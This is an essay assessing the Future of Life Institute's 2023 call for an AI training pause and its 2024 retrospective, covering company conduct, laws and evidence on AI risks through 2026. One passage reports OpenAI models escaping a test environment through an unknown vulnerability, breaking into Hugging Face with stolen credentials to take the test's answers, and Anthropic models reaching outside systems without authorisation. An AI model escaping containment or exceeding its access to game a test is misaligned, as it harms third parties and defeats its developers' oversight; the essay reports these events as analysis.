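# "The Pause Letter: One Year Later": the Future of Life Institute's 2024 review of its call for an AI pause

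## The March 2023 letter and the year that followed

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. FLI is a think tank founded in 2014, with staff in the United States and Europe. It works to steer new technologies away from what it calls extreme large-scale risks. Its president, Max Tegmark, and its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, are both professors of physics. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre published a short article, *The Pause Letter* (2024), in which he judged that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up".

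### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and if the labs could not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, under independent audit. FLI did not say how anyone would verify that a lab had stopped.

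OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, eight days before the letter's date. A pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would therefore have affected no existing products, only the next generation, which very few companies could build. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by training compute, the number of calculations used to build a model from data. For a language model, the usual estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of word-pieces in the training text. A model with 72 billion parameters trained on 7 trillion word-pieces therefore takes about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

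OpenAI has not published enough for anyone to calculate how much computation it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size and ability of AI models, gives a rough estimate of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in the data behind *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Anyone enforcing FLI's limit would first have needed the true figure from OpenAI.

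On 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI. The count reached 27,565 by early May and passed 30,000 by the anniversary. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers, signed after advising FLI on the text. Three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, also signed. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are not among the prominent signatories FLI listed.

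### What the companies did

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter in April 2023, speaking by video link to an event at MIT. An early version of the letter had said GPT-5 was already in training. "We are not and won't for some time," Altman said, adding that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He was more specific on 16 May, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*).

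If OpenAI kept to that plan, it trained no GPT-5 before mid-November 2023, about eight weeks after FLI's six months ran out. On a narrow reading, the leading AI company did roughly what FLI wanted with its next flagship model. But this was not the pause the letter called for, because nobody outside OpenAI could check it and no rival had joined it. Altman was also speaking only about GPT-5, whereas the letter covered anything more powerful than GPT-4. At MIT he said OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4", and The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* quotes him as saying that these raised safety issues the letter left out. He also told the senators that OpenAI saw nothing that would stop it from training its next model, so the gap before GPT-5 was a matter of OpenAI's own schedule.

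Its competitors spent the year catching up. By 22 March 2024 Google had a model that was probably larger than GPT-4 by FLI's measure, and Anthropic had one that scored about the same on tests. The French company Mistral was not far behind. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of all of them:

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Multiple of GPT-4 | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
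| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Hardware and length of training |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | Hardware details and test scores |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 | Test scores |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 | Cost of training |

Only Gemini Ultra clearly exceeds the threshold, and Epoch AI marks even that estimate as low-precision. The figure for Claude 3 Opus calls for particular caution because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose training compute is known. Anthropic may have used more compute than OpenAI did for GPT-4, or a good deal less. The figure also cannot be used to test whether compute is a good proxy for power, because Epoch AI assumed a link between the two to produce it.

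Judging by released models, growth in training compute did not speed up after the letter. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) used a growth rate of four times a year for the largest training runs. At that rate, a model trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP should have appeared by March 2024, but the largest released by then, Gemini Ultra, was at 5 × 10²⁵. Rahman and colleagues expected the first model above 10²⁶ before the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI, it arrived in February 2025, when Musk's company xAI released Grok-3.

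The number of large models below GPT-4's scale did grow. Rahman and colleagues count 42 models published in 2023 that were trained with more than 10²³ calculations, up from 21 in 2022. But 10²³ is about a two-hundredth of GPT-4's estimated compute, so FLI's proposed pause would have exempted nearly all of them.

Test results show a similar pattern. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-4 scores 125.8 and Claude 3 Opus, the best model out by the anniversary, scores 126.6, a gain of less than one point in a year. GPT-4 had gained about seven points over GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates a year earlier. The margin of error on each score is several points wide, so the exact gaps mean little, but they show no sign that the frontier was moving faster than before. Epoch AI does find an acceleration, from about 8 index points a year to about 15, and its best estimate for the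 start is 8 April 2024, about two weeks after Aguirre wrote. The 90% range for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which covers the whole year after the letter, so the acceleration may already have begun when he wrote.

At least one person at OpenAI expected AI progress to speed up after the letter's first year. Six days before the anniversary, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted on his blog a remark by OpenAI's Leopold Aschenbrenner that the year would prove "the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time to come".

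The year's releases are an imperfect measure of what companies did after the letter, though, because they train a model well before they release it. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it. Some models released before March 2024 therefore reflect decisions made before the letter, and some that were trained that year came out later. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, each trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and released by July 2024, may well have been in training before the anniversary.

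Spending is the better test of intentions, and Aguirre was right about the "vast investments in infrastructure" he mentions in the rest of his sentence. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $155 billion for 2023 and $251 billion for 2024, a rise of 62%. These totals cover each company's entire business. Outside Amazon, most of the money went into data centres, but data centres also run finished models for customers and do much else besides training. Most of the 2024 spending came after the letter's anniversary, but S&P Global reported that executives at Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft had already stressed, on calls about their results for the last quarter of 2023, that spending would keep rising and that much of it was for AI. Epoch AI, using company filings and adding Oracle to the group, finds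 growth of 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023, which began ten days after the date on the letter, to the end of 2025.

In the year after FLI asked for a pause, the best released models improved modestly, while the largest companies committed to building far more computing capacity. Aguirre's claim holds for these commitments, which mattered more than the model improvements to anyone hoping for a slowdown.

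### What governments and public figures did

The first two official responses came within days, but neither required companies to do anything. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group whose president had signed the letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, urged governments to follow its existing recommendations on AI ethics.

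The people concerned first argued about the pause in front of lawmakers at the Senate hearing of 16 May. The witnesses were Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who had signed the letter. Senator Josh Hawley asked each of them whether the signatories were right. Altman preferred requiring models to meet standards over a fixed-length pause, and he asked what would happen when the six months ended: "Do we pause for another six?" Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

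Marcus corrected Hawley, who had described the letter as a moratorium on all AI development, and said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to hold back the release of systems to something like 100 million people without outside review, but he did not think the training of GPT-5 necessarily had to stop. Senator Cory Booker said "There will be no pause", arguing that no body existed to enforce one. Marcus agreed, and said he had signed to draw attention to how serious the problems were. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, opposed a halt outright because "we have adversaries that are moving ahead".

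Eight weeks after the letter, nobody at the hearing defended its main demand, even though one of its signatories was a witness. Other ideas got more support. Senator Peter Welch compared AI systems to nuclear reactors, which require a licence to build, and Altman called it "a great analogy". Hawley wanted to let people harmed by AI sue the companies.

Two weeks later the heads of the leading labs did sign a public warning. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war (CAIS, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction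 Industry Leaders Warn* puts the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

The three men had now endorsed a description of the danger at least as grave as FLI's. But the CAIS statement contained no request, so signing it committed a company to nothing. In the retrospective, Aguirre stressed that the companies' leaders admitted the risks and carried on. FLI had been more sympathetic in its March 2023 FAQs, supposing that the labs would themselves like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training. A joint commitment would have relieved that pressure, but the labs did not make one.

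FLI first reviewed progress since the letter in September, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Aguirre complained that AI companies conceded a pause might be needed but could not or would not say when or how one might happen. Marcus was the harshest of the signatories FLI asked for comment. He saw plenty of talk and "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". He wrote that legislators had passed nothing new and that no major company had committed to openness about its training data.

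Others were more cheerful. The political scientist Danielle Allen called the faster pace of government work a relief, and Bengio praised the openness of lawmakers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, said he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and to see how people responded. Like Marcus, he described the letter as a signal. FLI had said in March that the measures it wanted would take longer than six months and that the proposed pause could help build the political will for them. Several of the people most closely involved seem never to have put much weight on the six-month pause itself.

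Firmer action came that autumn, when President Biden signed an executive order. In Aguirre's summary, it directed developers to share their safety test results with the government and called for rigorous standards and tools for evaluating AI systems. Rahman and colleagues add that it tied reporting duties to training compute, the measure FLI had suggested for the pause. The order required companies above the threshold to disclose information, but neither account mentions a requirement to stop a training run.

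The British government held the first global summit on AI safety, where 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. They committed in general terms to cooperate with each other on the safe and responsible development of AI. The declaration placed no duty on any developer.

The European Parliament's vote on the AI Act came last, nine days before the anniversary. Aguirre called the Act perhaps the most significant step of the year and the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. It too bases reporting requirements on training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, about half the estimate for GPT-4. A new European AI Office was to help implement and enforce it. On 22 March 2024, however, the Act was not yet law and imposed no obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) explained to subscribers that it still needed final checks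 and a formal endorsement by the member states.

Biden asked Congress for AI legislation in his State of the Union address that same month, but Congress had yet to pass any. A report commissioned by the US State Department came closest to FLI's original demand. It proposed, among other urgent steps, a ban on training models above a certain level of computing power. The report was advice from outside the government, which the department was free to ignore.

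In the retrospective, Aguirre applauded the executive order, the declaration and the Act, but described the most powerful systems as "still largely ungoverned". That was a reasonable description, since of the three only the executive order yet applied to developers, through a reporting duty in the United States. A year earlier, FLI had addressed its letter to the labs, with government action as a fallback. Aguirre now gave up on the labs: "Safety and responsibility will have to be imposed from the outside." He addressed his closing appeal to lawmakers.

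## The warnings FLI judged borne out, and how they stand now

In the retrospective, Aguirre justifies that appeal with a list of dangers: an explosion in misinformation and digital impersonation, automation that condemns millions of people to "economic disempowerment", help for terrorists who want to build biological or chemical weapons, and extreme concentration of power in "a few unelected individuals". He adds that there are many more.

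### Risks admitted and harms observed

Aguirre treats these dangers as confirmed because the heads of AI companies had since acknowledged them in newspaper interviews, at conferences, in joint statements and before the Senate. He gives no figures for any of the four dangers. The only concrete harm he mentions is deepfake pornography (sexual images of real people faked with AI), in complaining that companies face almost no legal liability for it.

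An admission and an observed harm are evidence of different things. If a chief executive tells senators that AI could help someone make a weapon, they learn that a well-informed person takes the possibility seriously, but not how likely it is or whether anyone has tried. When harm has been observed, researchers can count the victims and check whether something other than AI caused it. Admissions still carry some weight, since companies rarely volunteer that their products are dangerous. But a warning can also advertise a product's power or invite rules that suit the company giving it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that Anthropic's own warnings and calls for regulation have drawn accusations of hype and "regulatory capture".

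The admissions also do not match the list well. The CAIS statement was about extinction, which Aguirre does not list, and it did not mention jobs or misinformation.

FLI's 2023 letter had put its fears differently, as four questions about whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. A year later Aguirre kept the questions about propaganda and jobs, but wrote of millions of people instead of "all the jobs". He made the letter's remark about "unelected tech leaders" a separate risk and added weapons, which the letter had left out. He did not repeat the questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control, although he still called the systems "uncontrollable". In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026)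 quoted the original four questions in response to a warning from Anthropic.

### The evidence on each risk

On misinformation, recent experiments show that AI can change minds, though perhaps not by stealth. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Neither study measured how much false content is in circulation or whether AI can pass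 for a particular person, so they cannot confirm an "explosion" of misinformation or impersonation. For impersonation, Aguirre's example of deepfake pornography is better evidence than the executives' admissions, because it was already happening when he wrote.

The evidence on jobs points to a real but limited effect on people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, covered by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut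 hiring, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI may therefore be holding back young workers, though a general slump alone would not explain why exposed occupations do worse in the American and French data.

None of this amounts to the economic disempowerment of millions of people, though job statistics may lag behind the technology. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers still have jobs, but they increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it.

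The most direct test of the weapons warning is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Among 153 novices working in a real laboratory, help from AI models made no significant difference to completing a core set of biology tasks. This is much better evidence than testimony because it measures what untrained people can do in a laboratory.

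The null result is also out of date, because it comes from models of mid-2025. Anthropic reports that its best model in early 2025 could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that a year later its best model could complete tasks that take 12 hours. Software is not biology, but this progress is a reason not to assume that a null result from 2025 holds for the models of late 2026. The newest evidence is again a company's judgement about its own product. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapon.

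Concentration of power is harder to measure, and most of the figures are about money. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the AI story, and that a record one-third of American wealth is tied to the same shares. These figures show how much other people have invested in a few companies, which is not quite the same as how much power their leaders have.

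A more specific worry is that the company with the best model can use it to build the next one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In a remark that Willison (2026) posted in June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that a leading lab widens the imbalance of power when it uses its top model for frontier research. He suggested that anyone who wants to slow this process should have the leading lab abstain from using the model this way while everyone else gets access to it.

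A handful of companies lead the field, but rivals and governments still limit what any one of them can do, so Aguirre's "extreme concentration of power" overstates their position so far. According to Axios, Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap with American ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in the summer of 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two of its models for several weeks, and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another.

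Aguirre left loss of control off his list, but it has since produced the most striking observed events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. According to Nolan, the models were taking a cybersecurity test when they found a previously unknown vulnerability and used it to reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, and took the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without outside help, and OpenAI realised only days later that its own test was the cause. Axios names a second victim, Modal Labs. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet.

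Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over "the entire internet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In the actual incident, OpenAI did not know for some days what its own models had done, and one of their targets had to stop them. OpenAI could still shut the unreleased model down afterwards. This was far from the loss of control of civilisation that FLI had asked about, but outsiders observed and investigated it. Aguirre offered no such event for most of the risks he did list.

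### Company safety frameworks

Aguirre also wrote that the year had shown "beyond all doubt" that the companies' primary commitment was to speed and competitive advantage. He thought even those that took safety seriously kept experimenting until the experiments became "manifestly dangerous" and only then considered a pause. He compared this to braking when a car's front wheels are already over a cliff.

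This is a hostile description of company safety frameworks. In these policies, a developer lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build a weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests new models against the thresholds and commits to strengthening the safeguards on any model that reaches one before going further. At the highest thresholds, it may promise to stop. Nolan reports that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the "critical" tier of its Preparedness Framework until it can build better controls. For cyberattacks, a model is critical if it can find and exploit severe unknown flaws in real software, or attack highly secure targets, without human help, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026).

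*Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes that developers halt together when tests show danger, reports survey answers from 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. If developers pause only in that case, nobody gives up useful technology because of a danger that may never appear. Aguirre objects that such a pause could come too late, because a company can test for a capability only once it has trained a model that might have it, and by then people can steal the model or it can escape. The company also sets the thresholds, runs many of the tests and can change the rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, just as one of its models approached the top tier.

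### Slowing down in 2026

Anthropic was the first leading developer to raise the possibility of a slowdown that year. Its June post was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Its evidence included results from a standard exercise in speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic acknowledged that people were still better at choosing which problems to work on.

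Anthropic concluded that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The Council on Foreign Relations quotes its condition that several well-funded labs in several countries would have to agree. Anthropic was asking for the ability to pause, on terms that no company could meet alone, although Fortune described it as urging an industry-wide pause. Aguirre, by then FLI's president as well as its chief executive, still welcomed the post, saying it "should give everyone hope".

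Employees of frontier AI companies followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who signed. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. As Nolan points out, they did not ask any company to slow down at that time.

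Altman said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and that it had paused some internal development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, gave the break-in and the evidence about Astra as the reasons for strengthening safeguards. It described better security for research environments, wider monitoring of models' written reasoning and more research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

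Anthropic had said four days earlier that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios judged that "neither is stopping". Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom considered OpenAI's effort legitimate. But several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and he also thought more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

By 12 September Amodei had changed his emphasis. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, citing the faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face incident. He added that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen.

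Amodei revealed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and saying that no incident prompted it. One reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for something else anyway, which Amodei's statement does not settle.

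The delay is also much smaller than the one FLI asked for in 2023. It lasts about a quarter as long, applies to one company and lets other research continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, estimated its effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

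Lifland also examined a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it for AI research. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

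| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
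| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The waits have more effect than the one-time training delay because they recur with every new model. Even so, research continues during a wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both sets of estimates depend on one group's model of how AI will speed up its own development, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland and his colleagues also want AI research paused as soon as possible, which gives them more reason than most to judge half-measures inadequate. Still, the direction of the result is plausible without any such model. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, a complete six-week standstill would only cancel the extra progress it made in the previous six weeks.

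### Did the companies put speed first?

The order of events in 2026 favours Aguirre. OpenAI stopped some work only after its models had broken into another company, much as he had predicted, and then resumed. By December its strongest public model was GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI rates that model critical for cyberattacks, the tier at which it had pledged to pause until it had better controls. OpenAI can answer that it now has those controls, but that leaves the decision with the company, which was Aguirre's complaint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example of safety, and that the example is "woefully inadequate".

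But the companies did not always wait for manifest danger. OpenAI acted on Astra because it could not rule out a capability, which is a lower bar, and Anthropic delayed its training without an incident of its own. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. If adopted, such limits would hold developers back before the danger was manifest.

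"Beyond all doubt" was also too strong for a claim about motives, because a company that would prefer to slow down but fears its rivals behaves much like one that prefers speed. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with invented odds. If Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it leads and a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping alone would lower the odds. But every lab can reason this way about itself, and they cannot all be the safest. The case for outside rules is about equally strong whether the cause is ambition or fear of rivals, and the employees who signed the July statement were themselves asking for government help.

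Amodei also thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He likens it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it is less convincing about FLI's other aim for the pause, which was to agree on shared safety rules and outside audits. Amodei's own plan of September 2026 begins with outside evaluators inside each company and common standards between companies, and the labs could have started work on both with GPT-4.

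## What FLI asked lawmakers to do, and what has been done

In March 2024, Aguirre asked lawmakers for most of what FLI had requested a year earlier, but he left some of it out, including the pause.

| Request | Letter (March 2023) | Retrospective (March 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | At least six months, above GPT-4 | None |
| Shared safety protocols with outside audits | Yes | Yes |
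| Regulators | New authorities dedicated to AI | Empower "regulatory authorities" |
| Tracking of powerful systems and large stocks of computing power | Yes | Not listed |
| Watermarks and proof of origin for AI-made content | Yes | Not listed |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | Yes | Yes |
| Public money for technical safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Institutions to cope with disruption | Yes | Yes |
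| Cybersecurity standards | Not listed | Yes |

Aguirre's article leaves out tracking and watermarks, probably because it was short. FLI remained interested in both. In September 2023 it was asking governments to register large accumulations of computing power and to license powerful systems before release. In its recommendations on the US Senate's AI roadmap, it wanted developers to build in ways of tracing AI-made content, and cloud companies to cut off customers they knew were making harmful deepfakes.

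The omission of the pause is harder to explain by brevity. Aguirre called the letter's measures "more urgent than ever", which could include the pause, the main one, but he then listed only the others. Perhaps he saw little point in repeating a request that the labs had ignored and senators had dismissed.

He also named no agency, threshold, deadline or sum of money. The Future of Life Institute's April 2023 brief, *Policymaking In The Pause*, was more specific. It recommended mandatory outside audits for certain systems, limits on organisations' access to computing power, and national AI agencies.

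### The narrow alternative

Aguirre wanted the benefits of AI, but he thought better healthcare, scientific discovery and higher productivity did not require "vastly more complex, powerful, opaque, and uncontrollable systems". He proposed investing in "narrow and controllable general-purpose AI systems that solve specific global challenges".

Aguirre's wording is awkward, because a narrow system does one job and a general-purpose system does many, but he may have meant two kinds of system. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the usual example of the narrow kind. It is very good at one scientific problem and cannot write an email or break into a computer network. A controllable general-purpose system would be more like a chatbot that people understand well enough to correct and switch off. Aguirre was clearer in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*,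 which said the danger lies in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A tool can have one or two of these without being able to replace the people who use it.

Narrow systems are easier to test, since the tester knows what they are for. But Aguirre's claim that there was "no reason to believe" the benefits needed much more powerful systems has not held up. General-purpose models far stronger than GPT-4 now do original work in mathematics and science that GPT-4 could not. A more modest argument still holds, that people could benefit a good deal from weaker or more specialised systems while researchers learn to control the stronger ones. Such caution would delay some benefits, but the delay may be worth accepting.

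### Aeroplanes and reactors

Aguirre used two examples from American history to argue that regulation helps an industry. He credited the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration with making air travel convenient and safe. The 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote, "effectively shuttered the American nuclear energy industry", largely because of poor training, standards and procedures. He argued that a similar disaster would do the same to AI.

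The aviation example is fair but incomplete. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Two years later Congress put one agency in charge of the airspace for both civil and military flights, with the power to write and enforce safety rules. The federal government had already been licensing pilots and certifying aircraft since the 1920s, so the agency did not introduce safety regulation. Flying became far safer and far more common in the decades that followed, but jet engines, radar and careful accident investigation also contributed.

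But Congress acted after a disaster, and Aguirre hoped lawmakers would regulate AI before one. Aviation regulators also knew what a safe aeroplane was supposed to do. Aguirre says AI developers do not know what their next generation of systems will be capable of, so a regulator would have to write rules for those systems without knowing what they could do.

The nuclear example is weaker. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered from 1974 on. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast, and building costs had soared. After the accident, reactors already under construction kept opening, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990.

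The Three Mile Island accident worsened the nuclear industry's troubles but did not cause them. It brought stricter rules, longer delays and more public opposition, and utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. The United States already had a specialised nuclear regulator in 1979, with the power to license reactors, but that was not enough. This matters because FLI says regulators "must be empowered" but says little about what they should do.

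### Regulators and binding rules

The United States at first moved away from what FLI had asked for. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, as he confirmed to Congress in The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation ended developers' duty to report to the government. A later order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order.

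A June 2026 executive order revived part of the idea. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

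On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House, which The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The same day Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the new term as "super intelligence". FLI had spent the previous year campaigning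 to prohibit superintelligence.

The administration has some power to intervene. It used export controls that summer to make Anthropic suspend two models. But that decision covered particular products, while Aguirre had asked for standing rules that a company could read in advance.

In the United States, such rules have come from the states. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from autumn 2025, describes California's Senate Bill 53 as the first US law to require AI companies to be open about their safety protocols. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets up a way to report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, and New York's creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

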